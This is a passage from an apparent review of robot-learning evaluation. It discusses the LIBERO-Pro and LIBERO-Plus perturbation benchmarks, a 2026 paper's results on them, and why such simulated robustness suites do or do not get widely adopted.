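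This is consistent with a preference for hardware, but one such paper can't show that its authors considered a simulated suite and rejected it. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) is evidence against such a preference, because it is about controlling physical robots but still reports results on two simulated perturbation tests. These tests, LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, are altered versions of LIBERO, a widely used set of robot-arm tasks with written instructions. LIBERO-Pro swaps the positions of objects, restyles them, rewords the instruction or changes the task. On LIBERO-Plus, the success rate of the model trained only on LIBERO fell most, by 36.5 percentage points, when the robot started in a different position.

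For comparison with the robot policy π0.5, the study took that policy's LIBERO-Pro results from an earlier paper instead of running it again. Standard scores are meant to be reused this way, and Hubert and colleagues did the same with the Real-World RL suite in 2021. The LIBERO tests may be adopted more easily because they make fixed kinds of changes to a benchmark that many robot-learning groups already use for training. But that is a guess from a single paper, and the Real-World RL suite and RRLS also altered popular tasks in fixed ways, which wasn't enough to get them widely adopted.
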